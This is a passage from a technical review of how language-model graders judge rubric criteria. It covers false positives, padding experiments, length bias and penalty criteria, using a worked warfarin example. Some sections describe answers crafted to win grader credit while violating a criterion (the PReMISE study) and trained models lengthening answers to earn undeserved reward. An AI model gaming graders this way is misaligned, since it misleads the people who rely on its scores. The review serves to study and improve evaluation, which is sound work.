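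The answer never mentions bleeding and gives no maximum dose. It meets neither criterion, so its correct score is zero. A one-line answer, "Ask your pharmacist before taking ibuprofen", also deserves zero, but the longer answer contains several sentences that a grader could mistake for the required content.

**Partly met compound criteria** made up 36.0% of the cases, in which the grader accepted an answer that met only some parts of a requirement. In nearly all of these (32.9% of the total), the answer met one of two required conditions and the grader overlooked the other. In the invented answer, the third sentence recommends paracetamol, and the grader could mistake the phrase "recommended dose" in the fourth for the missing figure. This error was the most common, even though the grading instructions explicitly required every part of a criterion to be met.

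**Implied content treated as stated** made up 34.6%. A grader can easily infer from "blood thinner" and "irritate the lining of the stomach" that the combination might cause bleeding, and then credit the answer for saying so. In about half of these cases, the grader inferred a claim that the answer never made. In most of the rest, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification.

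Zhu gives an example of an inferred claim. One criterion required an answer about refrigerators to say that the liquid refrigerant passes through an expansion valve, which lowers its pressure. The answer never mentioned a valve, and Zhu had not inserted a substitute sentence. The answer did say that expansion cools the refrigerant, which met a different criterion. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked both criteria as met. Correct content, like padding, can therefore lead to a false positive.

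**Imprecise matching** made up the remaining 29.4%. In most of these cases (21.1% of all cases), the grader checked only that the answer touched on the right topic. For example, "It interacts with a number of medicines" shares the topic of drug interactions with criterion A but omits the interaction's effect. In the other cases, the grader accepted a related idea in place of the required one. An example would be accepting stomach irritation as equivalent to bleeding.

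A grader that gave this answer credit for both criteria would score it at 100%. The link to length is an inference, however, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often each type of error occurred in answers of different lengths. Their one piece of indirect evidence is that the mix of types hardly changed during training, even though answers grew much longer and wrong credits became more common under the weaker grader. The mix also differed little between the two graders, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors. If length contributes, it seems to increase all three types.

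The shares are approximate because a wrong verdict on criterion A could count as implied content or as imprecise matching, depending on which sentence the grader relied on. The instructions also required GPT-5.4 to begin each description by stating that the grader had failed, so if the panel was wrong about a case, the training grader still received a diagnosis for a mistake it had not made.

Human labels confirm that giving full credit for partial evidence is a common error. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people label 2,458 individual criteria on research reports and coding agents' logs. They found two main kinds of error in frontier graders. Some graders treated fragments of evidence as fully meeting a criterion, which produces false positives on rewarded criteria. Others added requirements that were not in the criterion,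 which produces false negatives.

One criterion required a table row on a particular study to include the study's title, a statistical test and a point about industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that instead contained the market, the study period and the main conclusion. Peng and colleagues had already removed criteria that combined several independent conditions, so partial credit can persist even after that step.

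### Reversing the answer

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grader accepts answers written to violate a criterion, a worse failure than accepting a near miss. They drew 500 conversations from HealthBench and picked one criterion for each. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote one answer intended to meet the criterion and another intended to violate it, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then graded each answer separately. It correctly marked the criterion as met by the first answer and not met by the second in only 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs.

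| Verdict on the answer meant to meet the criterion | Verdict on the answer meant to violate it | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | 186 (37.7%) |
| Met | Met | 107 (21.7%) |
| Not met | Not met | 112 (22.7%) |
| Not met | Met | 88 (17.8%) |

Qwen marked 195 of the 493 violating answers as met, or 39.6% (the sum of the second and fourth rows). It also marked as met 293 of the answers meant to meet the criterion, or 59.4%. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of answer is about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports that 39.6% of verdicts were unchanged, but its counts give 44.4%, so the division among the other three outcomes is less certain than the 37.7% figure.

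The low score probably reflects a weak grader more than a universal problem. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single verdicts about whether a response had followed one part of its instructions, and also averaged accuracy over met and unmet criteria. On the easier part of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65%, close to its result in the reversal test, while Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 90%. Stronger models have trouble with difficult cases too. GPT-4o fell from 84% on the easier part to 56% on the harder part, which consists of verdicts that four models still disputed after a second look.

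Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous criteria or badly constructed answers may explain some of the failures. A 7B model wrote both answers and may not have followed its instructions, and a manual check can miss subtle medical errors. The paper does not report answer lengths. It also does not report penalty criteria separately, although HealthBench contains many of them and "meeting" one means committing a fault. The experiment therefore shows that a small grader can miss a reversal of content, but it does not show whether this happens more often in long answers.

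A companion test kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. Qwen changed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma, another open model, and 32.2% of answers by Llama. Many of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, if one version requires an answer to recommend a treatment and the other requires it to advise against the treatment, an answer that never mentions the treatment fails both. Qwen marked both versions as "not met" for 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of Llama's. It marked both as "met" for only 0.8% and 3.1%, so although it accepted many violating answers, it was far from accepting everything.

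### Direct evidence on length

No published study appears to report the false-positive rate on single criteria at several answer lengths. The closest result suggests the opposite of this section's claim that extra text wins undeserved credit. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B to judge, from logs of AI agents handling simulated airline and retail customer service, whether each agent had completed the whole task. The simulator's database supplied the true outcome. A *false pass* is a verdict of success on a task that failed.

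The researchers compared a generic grading prompt with a rubric they had refined on examples with known outcomes. Of the 62 tasks in the test set, 52 had failed. The researchers reported false-pass rates for the shortest and longest thirds of the logs, and subtracting those cases from the totals gives the figures for the middle third.

| Length of log | Failed tasks | False passes, generic prompt | False passes, refined rubric |
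|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 18 | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) |
| Middle third | 17 | 4 (24%) | 3 (18%) |
| Longest third | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The longest logs had no false passes, though they should have had the most if length alone made a grader lenient. But the numbers are small, and with the generic prompt, a difference at least as unlikely as the one between the shortest and longest thirds would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The type of task may also explain the difference. With the same prompt, the grader passed 7 of 16 failed airline tasks but only 2 of 36 failed retail tasks, and the paper does not break down the length results by task type.

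Length also means something different in an agent's log than in a written answer, so the result may not carry over to answers graded criterion by criterion. A log may be long because the agent kept trying and failing, which leaves a clear record of failure that extra paragraphs in a written answer seldom contain. A short log may end in a confident but false report of success. In one of the airline cases, the booking system rejected the payment, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked, and the grader with the generic prompt passed it.

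*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the items in each of six datasets into four equal groups by length and measured the graders' accuracy in each group. The pattern varied by dataset. On WP-Bench, accuracy did not fall as outputs grew longer, and some graders were more accurate on longer ones. The graders judged whole outputs, in some cases by pairwise preference, and accuracy doesn't separate errors that raise a score from errors that lower it.

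Peng and colleagues report results for single criteria, but they compare research reports with coding logs, not shorter and longer texts of the same kind. The reports averaged about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and the logs about 49,400. Of 18 graders, 17 were less accurate on the logs. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 74.0%, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 91.4% to 89.4%. The human annotators also did worse on the logs, so the task was probably harder.

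Graders were not always more lenient when they made more errors. GPT-5.4 was strict with the coding logs, often treating optional conditions as required, but was more lenient with the much shorter research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was more lenient with the logs than with the reports. Long material may therefore make a grader less reliable without making it more lenient, and whether it makes the grader stricter or more lenient may depend on the model.

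A clear answer key may also limit the effect. Lin concluded that small graders working from a rubric do not show the length bias reported for pairwise judging, and that they give the same scores as the most expensive graders. However, graders that agree could still share the same false positives.

Zhu's data could test this more directly. Some unmet criteria have a near-miss sentence in the answer and others have nothing in its place, but Zhu does not report separate error rates for these two groups. The published data do not label the near-miss sentences, but readers can identify them because they recur in answers that lack the same criterion. If Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly accepted unmet criteria more often when such a sentence was present, that would support the idea that extra near-miss text causes false positives. Equal rates would suggest that the errors come mainly from the wording of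 the criteria or from the rest of the answer.

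## Experiments that add length without adding substance

Longer answers usually contain more material, so neither Sharma and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues could show that length itself raised the scores they studied.

A *fixed-substance test* separates the effect of length from the effect of added content. An experimenter adds *padding*, text that lengthens an answer without adding relevant content, and grades the answer with and without it. The correct score is the same for both versions, so any gain is undeserved. Zhao and colleagues instead asked a model for a more detailed answer, which is not a fixed-substance test because the extra detail can include required content.

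### Ways to lengthen an answer

It is hard to change an answer's length and nothing else. The short answer that warns the warfarin patient not to take ibuprofen meets criterion A, on bleeding risk, but not criterion B, on paracetamol and its maximum daily dose. An experimenter could pad this answer in several ways.

| Method | Example of added text | What may change besides length |
|---|---|---|
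| Duplicate the answer | The whole warning again | The answer looks careless |
| Repeat a sentence or two | "Again, avoid ibuprofen." | The answer looks slightly careless |
| Restate the question | "You asked whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache while you take warfarin." | Words from the question may match a criterion |
| Add a stock phrase | "Always check with a pharmacist before taking a new medicine." | The phrase may meet a criterion |
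| Have a model expand the text | "This matters even if you take ibuprofen only occasionally." | New facts, smoother wording or more formatting |

Duplicating text is the surest way to add length without changing the content, but few real answers repeat themselves like this. Duplication is also a weak test of the errors described in the previous section, because a second copy of the warning contains nothing new that a grader could mistake for a paracetamol dose. A grader might therefore ignore duplicated text and still give undeserved credit for a new paragraph about painkillers.

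Stock phrases and restated questions are more realistic padding, but they sometimes add substance. If a rubric rewards advice to consult a professional, a stock sentence suggesting that the reader ask a pharmacist deserves the point.

Having a model expand the answer produces text closest to the long answers that graders receive in practice, but it is the hardest method to control. A model that elaborates on the warning could easily suggest paracetamol as an alternative. If it also gives the daily maximum, the answer meets B, and a higher score is correct. The model may add new facts even when told not to, so someone has to check each expanded answer against each criterion.

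### Yes-or-no verdicts on lengthened answers

No published padding experiment appears to record verdicts on individual rubric criteria. The closest is *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND. GPT-4o mini rewrote answers in several ways that should not affect the verdict. One rewrite added explanation and another compressed the text, both with instructions to preserve the facts. Gemini 3 Pro checked the rewrites, and a human reviewer accepted them without edits. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick then graded them.

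Two of the benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, test how models respond to harmful requests. The grader usually gives a yes-or-no verdict, for example on whether the answer violates a safety policy. Such a verdict resembles grading on a single criterion more than an overall quality score does. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four graders.

| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
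|---|---|---|
| None (same answer graded repeatedly) | 83.3% | 68.2% |
| Different spacing or indentation | 72.5% to 82.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Shorter version | 72.5% | Not reported |

On FORTRESS, graders were 18 points less accurate on lengthened answers than on unchanged ones. But they were 26 points less accurate on paraphrases, which reword the answer without aiming to lengthen it, so rewording could explain the whole drop for lengthened answers. On HarmBench, the graders were more accurate on lengthened answers than on unchanged ones.

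These figures are rough because each test used only about ten answers, so a single verdict can move a grader's accuracy by up to ten points. Dev and colleagues also do not report whether the wrong verdicts were too lenient or too strict. If longer text made one grader too lenient and another too strict, both could have the same accuracy.

Their results on student essays have the same gap. The graders scored these essays from 1 to 6, and their average error was almost identical for lengthened and shortened versions: 1.3 points for both with Claude, 1.1 for both with Gemini, 0.4 for both with Llama, and 0.6 and 0.5 with GPT-4o. This pattern would appear if length had no effect, but also if the graders scored long essays too high and short ones too low by the same amount.

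Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, recorded scores on single criteria, but they changed much more than length. They gave a model one criterion and asked it to write an answer that would score highly while violating the criterion's intent. DeepSeek-V3 then scored the answer from 0 to 10. A third model, which did not see the score, decided whether the answer violated the criterion. With a rubric the researchers derived from human preferences, 46.4% of attempts scored at least 7 and, according to the third model, were violations.

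People agreed with only 72.7% of the violations that the third model identified. If that rate applied to all of them, about 34% of the attempts both scored highly and violated the criterion. An answer can therefore get credit for a single criterion that it violates, at least when its writer is trying to deceive the grader. The criteria were general, for use across many questions, and it is probably easier to appear to meet such criteria than to appear to state a particular fact. The overall rate also doesn't separate padding from other forms of deception.

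### Padding short student answers

The most thorough padding experiment concerns scores for whole answers. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, padded 545 answers that 318 students had written for a test of personal and professional skills. Each of the test's 30 questions describes a situation and asks how to respond. One describes two friends leading a group project who disagree over how strictly to schedule the work, and asks how they could have collaborated better. Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test.

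In Walsh and Ivan's scoring system, language models from the GPT-5 family first look for relevant features in the answer, such as a way of resolving the conflict. A regression formula, fitted to ratings by trained people, then combines these features into a score from 1 to 5. The first step resembles grading by criteria, but they report only the final scores. They chose answers from across the whole range of scores, so most scores could rise or fall.

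Four kinds of text were appended to each answer. In the table, *d* is the average change, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Added text | Mean length (words) | Mean score | *d* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | |
| A copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 (−0.33 to −0.16) |
| A sentence naming the tested skill | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.07) |
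| A rephrasing of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.09) |
| A stock phrase | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.24) |

Rephrasing the scenario made the answers 77% longer but left the average score almost unchanged. The upper end of the confidence interval is a gain of about a tenth of a point. Duplication lowered the score by 0.29 points, which Walsh and Ivan attribute to a loss of clarity.

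The stock phrase, "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner," raised the average score by 0.17 points, although it added far fewer words than the rephrased scenario. The gain may be deserved, because the test rewards considerate handling of conflict, and Walsh and Ivan acknowledge that such phrases may contain some relevant information. The phrase also reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 1.17 to 1.02, while naming the skill or rephrasing the scenario reduced it only to about 1.15. This suggests the phrase mainly helped weak answers, perhaps by supplying something they lacked, though strong answers also had less room to improve.

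In a companion test, Walsh and Ivan kept each answer's text the same but paired it with the wrong question. The average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same skill. Relevance therefore had a strong effect on scores, while added length had little. The smaller drop for same-skill questions is consistent with graders giving more undeserved credit to closely related text, although an answer about collaboration may show some real skill even when it addresses the wrong situation.

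An earlier experiment with duplicated answers had the opposite result. According to Walsh and Ivan, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) found that duplication raised the scores given by a transformer-based essay scorer by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6, or 19% of the available range. Walsh and Ivan use "transformer-based" for an older type of scoring system, although large language models are transformers too. In their own test, duplication lowered scores by 7% of the available range.

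*AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) suggests why repetition might raise scores in older systems. Its tests of several neural essay scorers indicated that the scorers treated an essay as a "bag of words", a collection of words instead of a connected text. Repeating a good paragraph would give such a scorer more of the words that good essays contain.

However, the two duplication studies differed in the writing they scored as well as in the age of their systems. People often give long essays high marks, as they did in one of the collections that Kucia and colleagues studied, and a scorer trained on such marks can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The answers in Walsh and Ivan's study averaged only 54 words, and the test did not assess writing skill. Walsh and Ivan tested one system on one assessment and caution that systems built on weaker models may behave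 differently.

### Expanded and truncated answers in pairs

The clearest signs of a preference for length come from experiments in which a model expanded answers, but these experiments used pairwise comparisons. Soumik used 50 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash lengthened its own short answers and was supposed to add detail without adding new facts.

A grader could prefer the longer version because of its length or because it mistakes elaboration for completeness. Soumik therefore added 25 truncation pairs, each comparing a full answer of about 485 words with a version cut to about 182.

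| Grader | Expansion pairs: bias toward the longer answer | Truncation pairs: chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The truncation results are informative only alongside the expansion results, because a grader that always chose the longer answer would get every truncation pair right. Claude and GPT-4o did not favour the longer answer when it added only elaboration, but they almost always chose it when it added content, so their choices on the truncation pairs must reflect completeness.

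The case is less clear for Llama and the two Gemini models, since a preference for length could explain much of both columns. But the longer answer was nearly three times as long as the shorter one in both sets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still went from a preference of +0.40 for the longer answer to choosing it in every pair, so completeness probably contributed to the rise. Pairing a short, complete answer with a long, incomplete one would separate the two explanations better.

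The expansion pairs may not have held the substance fixed. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the expansion was shorter than the original, so the model must have rewritten the text instead of only adding to it. Soumik scored each pair by which answer was actually longer, which corrects the direction of the bias but doesn't make the contents equal.

Some of the apparent preference for length could be a preference for formatting, if the expanded answers had more of it. In a separate test, Soumik showed the graders the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold type. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias toward the formatted version was +0.76, Claude's was +0.68 and GPT-4o's was only +0.10. Formatting is unlikely to be the full explanation, since Claude strongly favoured it and still leaned toward the shorter answer.

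### Repeated sentences in four languages

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, used cruder padding, appending repeated sentences to ten good answers in each of four languages. This made each answer longer and slightly worse. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then chose between the original and the padded answer. Each pair was tested at two levels of padding and in both orders, giving 40 comparisons per language.

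| Language | Chose the padded answer |
|---|---|
| English | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Arabic | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Swahili | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Hindi | 10 of 40 (25%) |

A grader that chose at random and never declared a tie would pick the padded answer about half the time, so this small grader preferred the original even in Hindi. Some of its wrong choices probably reflect inconsistency more than a bias toward length. Across all of KC's tests, which included other kinds of damage to the answers, reversing the order of the two answers changed the grader's verdict on 37% of the English pairs and 52% of the Swahili pairs.

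KC concludes that length misleads the grader more easily in Hindi than in English. The difference is suggestive, but each figure is based on only ten original answers, so one or two unusual answers could explain much of it.

### Answers that people rated as equal

Some researchers look at pairs of answers that people have rated as ties, instead of editing answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has graders compare two answers on separate qualities such as relevance, truthfulness and safety. When people called a comparison a tie and the grader did not, the grader chose the longer answer in 68.7% of cases. The figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

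*Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar tendency in models that take speech as input. The experiment used pairs of spoken chatbot answers that people had rated as ties, where one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other. Every model tested favoured the longer answer. Because the answers were spoken, visual formatting such as headings or bullet points is unlikely to explain this result.

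However, two answers that people rate as tied can contain different information. One may have an extra useful fact and the other a clearer explanation. The longer answer could also be slightly better, but not by enough for people to prefer it. These studies suggest that length, or something associated with it, often decides close comparisons, but they do not hold the substance fixed.

### Why the results differ

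Studies disagree largely because they add different kinds of text. Repetition is easy to notice and makes an answer worse, and both GPT-5-based scoring and a small Qwen model marked it down. Fluent elaboration resembles the detail in a good answer, and three of Soumik's five graders tended to prefer it. Zheng and colleagues tested something between the two by repeating a list in different words, which misled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 but rarely GPT-4.

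Newer graders seem better at rejecting obvious repetition, but they do not all ignore length. Gemini 2.5 Pro is much more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, yet it had one of the strongest preferences for expanded answers. The particular model seems to matter more than its age. Two models behaved fairly consistently across tests. Llama 3.3-70B had the strongest length preference in Soumik's test, and in *PRIMEAPE* it favoured longer answers 9.9 percentage points more than people did. Qwen2.5-7B usually rejected KC's repeated sentences, and in *PRIMEAPE* it favoured longer answers 1.9 points less than people did.

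The judge's instructions also affect the results. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) padded one of two candidate answers with redundant but fluent text and tried several judging prompts on five small open models. With the ordinary prompt, between 4% and 11% of outcomes shifted toward the padded answer. With the most resistant prompt, at most 2% did. In Soumik's expansion pairs, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step moved its bias from −0.04 to +0.26.

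The form of grading may make the largest difference. Suppose padding makes an answer seem better to a grader by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. If the grader compares the padded answer with an otherwise identical one and tends to avoid ties, this advantage can decide every pair. If it scores each answer separately, the average score rises by only 0.1. If it gives a met or not-met verdict, padding changes the verdict only when the unpadded answer was already within 0.1 points of being accepted.

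A grader with a large pairwise bias may therefore change few of its verdicts on single criteria when an answer gets longer. There is no reliable way to convert Soumik's +0.44 for Llama into an increase in wrongly accepted criteria, so it does not mean that Llama would accept 44% more unmet criteria in a longer answer. Conversely, a grader might ignore length when comparing whole answers but wrongly accept a padded paragraph as meeting a specific requirement.

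### Testing unmet criteria directly

The missing experiment would start with answers that experts agree fail a given criterion. Unlike the answers in Gulaya's padding test, these would have room to score higher.

The reversal test by Bagaria and colleagues provides a useful model, because it changed only the answer. The new experiment would instead add text that leaves the criterion unmet. It would need several kinds of added text, each at several lengths, such as two, four and eight times the original. For the warfarin answer and criterion B, the versions could look like this:

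| Version | Example | What more false positives would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, graded again | The original warning | Random variation between gradings |
| Reworded at the same length | "Ibuprofen and warfarin together raise the risk of bleeding, so don't combine them." | An effect of wording |
| Repetition | The warning several times | An effect of length |
| Fluent text on another subject | A paragraph on sleep and screen use | An effect of length or fluency |
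| Related text that falls short | "Many people take paracetamol for a headache." | Confusion with the required content |

The first two versions are controls. Without them, an experimenter could conclude that length caused changes that would have occurred anyway, as the results from Dev and colleagues illustrate. Comparing the last two versions at the same length would show whether the subject of the added text matters more than its amount.

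People who have not seen the grader's verdicts would then check that every padded answer still fails the criterion. A model could help them find doubtful cases, but it should not make the final decision. In the study by Roy and colleagues, people rejected more than a quarter of the violations that a model had identified. If the experiment used a similar model to confirm that the answers fail, many apparent false positives could be correct verdicts. The checkers would remove any answer that now meets the criterion, along with the other versions of that answer at the same length, so that each comparison still covers the same cases.

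The experiment would mainly measure the change in *f*, the share of unmet criteria that the grader wrongly marks as met, at each length and for each kind of text. Because every padded answer has an unpadded counterpart, the experimenter could count the verdicts that changed in each direction. If padding changed 7% of verdicts from "not met" to "met" and 2% the other way, *f* would rise by five percentage points. If the cases were independent, about 280 unmet criteria would give an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level. Zhu found that errors cluster on particular criteria and answers, so a real experiment would need more cases, drawn from many rubrics.

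The same answers should also include some criteria that they do meet, because padding can bury required content as well as imitate it. If *c* is the share of criteria met and *m* is the share of those that the grader misses, then

$$\text{change in score} = (1-c)\,\Delta f - c\,\Delta m$$

Here Δ means the change caused by padding. For an answer that meets 40% of its criteria, a rise of five percentage points in *f* adds 3 points to the score. If padding also raised *m* by three points, that would subtract 1.2 points, leaving a net gain of 1.8. A test that recorded only the total score would not detect most of the additional errors.

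An experimenter could start with Zhu's method of assembling answers from prewritten sentences. Adding more such sentences, some on unrelated subjects and some close to a missing requirement, could produce thousands of padded answers at exact lengths. This would take little human checking. People would check each sentence against the criteria only once, then check a sample of the assembled answers in case two sentences that don't meet a requirement separately meet it together.

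## Penalty criteria and other checks for what should be absent

Extra text can earn an answer points if the grader mistakes it for something the rubric rewards. It can also let the answer keep points it should lose, if the grader overlooks something the rubric prohibits. On a penalty criterion, "met" means the answer has the fault and loses points, so wrongly marking the criterion "not met" raises the score.

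Suppose the padded answer to the warfarin patient, which mentions paracetamol without a dose, also suggests near the end that the patient skip warfarin for a few days and take ibuprofen instead. It meets criterion A (+5), misses B (+4) and commits the fault in C (−4). Its correct score is (5 − 4)/9, or 11%.

| Verdict on B (paracetamol with dose) | Verdict on C (suggests stopping warfarin) | Score |
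|---|---|---|
| Not met (correct) | Met (correct) | 11% |
| Met (wrong) | Met (correct) | 56% |
| Not met (correct) | Not met (wrong) | 56% |
| Met (wrong) | Not met (wrong) | 100% |

Either error alone raises the dangerous answer's score to 56%, which is the correct score for the short, harmless answer. Under some scoring rules, missing a fault raises the score even more. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that interpret images, a confirmed violation cancels the credit for everything else. The warfarin answer would deserve zero under that rule, and overlooking one sentence would raise its score by 56 points.

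The reversal also complicates claims that graders are lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grading errors, concludes that most errors by rubric graders are false acceptances. It relies partly on error rates from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose training rubrics contain only positive weights. On such rubrics, a bias toward answering "met" can't be told apart from leniency toward the answer, because both raise the score. On penalty criteria, a bias toward "met" would lead to too many deductions, while leniency would lead to too few.

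### More room for faults, and more text to search

Even a perfect grader should deduct more often as answers get longer. If each passage independently has a 1% chance of containing a given fault, about 5% of five-passage answers will contain it, compared with about 18% of 20-passage answers. This can happen even if longer text is no less accurate per sentence, and research on whether it is less accurate is mixed. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites two studies that found more factual errors in later-generated text and one that found lower precision in longer outputs, but also one in which longer descriptions did not lead to more hallucinations. At the other extreme, *VERDI* (2026) notes that a text trivially satisfies accuracy checks when it makes no factual claims.

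A real grader may also miss a larger share of faults when it has more text to search, and this can hide the increase in faults with length. Suppose 20% of short answers contain a fault and the grader catches 90% of those cases, so it deducts points from 18% of short answers. If 40% of long answers contain the fault but the grader catches only 45% of those cases, it also deducts points from 18% of long answers. Someone who saw only the verdicts would find no relationship between length and the fault.

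Penalty criteria for omissions work differently. The rubric-writing instructions in *ARES* (2026) assign negative points to critical omissions as well as to errors, and the grading prompt in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) defines a pitfall as a mistake or an omission. A criterion such as "Fails to mention bleeding risk", worth −5, works like a presence criterion with the sign changed. Added text can only help an answer avoid the penalty, and the grader gives false credit when it marks missing content as present.

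### How the two kinds of criteria respond to length

Mahmoud and colleagues measured separately how length relates to presence criteria and to absence criteria. They took answers to 500 medical prompts from a model at eight stages of its training, during which the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics have no negative weights, so the absence criteria are worded like "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", and "met" means the answer avoids the fault.

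A simple correlation over all 4,000 answers would mix the effect of length with differences between prompts. They therefore subtracted each prompt's average length from the lengths of its eight answers, did the same with the share of criteria met, and correlated the two sets of differences. An invented case with two prompts and two answers to each shows why.

| Prompt and stage | Length (characters) | Criteria met | Length minus prompt's mean | Criteria met minus prompt's mean |
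|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, early | 1,000 | 60% | −500 | −5 points |
| Easy, late | 2,000 | 70% | +500 | +5 points |
| Hard, early | 3,000 | 20% | −500 | −5 points |
| Hard, late | 4,000 | 30% | +500 | +5 points |

The correlation between the original columns is −0.76 because the hard prompt gets long answers that meet few criteria. After the subtraction, the correlation is +1 because the longer answer to each prompt meets more criteria.

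The next table gives the real results. Verified-correctness criteria require the grader to check whether claims are true, and constraints prohibit particular content.

| Criteria | Share of rubric weight | Correlation with length (*r*) | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All presence criteria | 90.2% | +0.525 | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Safety disclaimers only | 8.4% | +0.421 | 25.6% | 60.4% |
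| All absence criteria | 8.6% | −0.005 | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Verified correctness only | 3.6% | +0.068 | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Constraints only | 5.0% | −0.087 | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The contrast does not seem to arise only because absence criteria are scarce. Scarcity could contribute, since a score based on one or two criteria per prompt is noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. But safety disclaimers, a kind of presence criterion, carry about the same weight as all the absence criteria together, and their correlation with length is +0.421.

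The relationship with length could also be weak if nearly every answer avoided the faults, because scores would then barely vary. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) graded 25 models on their replies to people in suicidal or self-harm crises. The median model met 98.2% of the weighted criteria on not moralising and 94.5% of those on avoiding harmful content, but only 46.0% of those on calming the situation. The first two scores leave almost no variation for length to explain. In Mahmoud and colleagues, answers met only about half of the absence criteria, so those scores are far from the maximum.

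The subtraction removes differences between prompts, but it doesn't isolate length, because the eight answers to a prompt come from different stages of training and also differ in what the model had learned by then. The +0.525 could still reflect both real coverage and false positives. The −0.005 could mean that longer answers contained no more faults than shorter ones, or that the grader missed the additional faults.

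The weights determine how much these changes affect the score. The 14.9-point gain on presence criteria adds about 13.4 points to the average score, while the 2-point decline on absence criteria subtracts less than 0.2. With equal weight on the two types, the net gain would be about 6.5 points. HealthBench gives absence criteria more weight, so a similar decline there would lower the score more, but presence criteria would still have the larger effect.

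### When correctness verdicts and errors both rise

Answers met 36.2% of the verified correctness criteria before training and 39.1% after it, although they contained more incorrect claims by the end. The same model's answers to HealthBench questions show the same pattern, with the share of correctness criteria met rising from 68.5% to 73.2% and the share of constraints met falling from 73.9% to 69.4%. The decline on constraints would be expected if longer answers have more room for faults, but the rise on correctness is harder to explain.

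The graders may have missed errors in the longer answers. One criterion in the rubrics is that an answer "contains no medically incorrect statements". To apply it, a grader must check every claim in the answer, and the longer answers contained more claims.

The all-or-nothing form of the criterion could also produce the pattern. A single error is enough for "not met", and further errors don't change the verdict. Suppose four of ten answers have no errors and six have two each. If training doubles the errors in those six and leaves the other four unchanged, the total rises from 12 to 24, yet 40% of the answers still deserve "met". Nearly two-thirds of the correctness verdicts were already "not met" before training, so many additional errors could have occurred in answers that would have failed anyway. A graded scale is more sensitive to additional errors. When the same panel rated factual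 accuracy on a seven-point scale that counted errors, the trained model scored 0.85 points lower.

Alternatively, some correctness criteria may concern only one part of the answer. The model could have learned to get that part right while adding mistakes elsewhere, and a rise in satisfaction of those criteria would then reflect a real improvement.

Another result suggests that the all-or-nothing explanation is incomplete. For 200 of the prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues correlated the share of correctness criteria met with the number of incorrect claims, again after subtracting each prompt's average. If the criteria cover the whole answer and the grader applies them accurately, answers with more errors should fail more often. Answers that had already failed would weaken this relationship but not remove it. The correlation was close to zero, both on these prompts (+0.039) and on HealthBench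 (−0.029). This suggests that the criteria are too narrow, the grader misses errors, or the incorrect claims were miscounted. To find out which, someone would have to look for errors in the answers that the panel passed as error-free.

### Violations overlooked in long outputs

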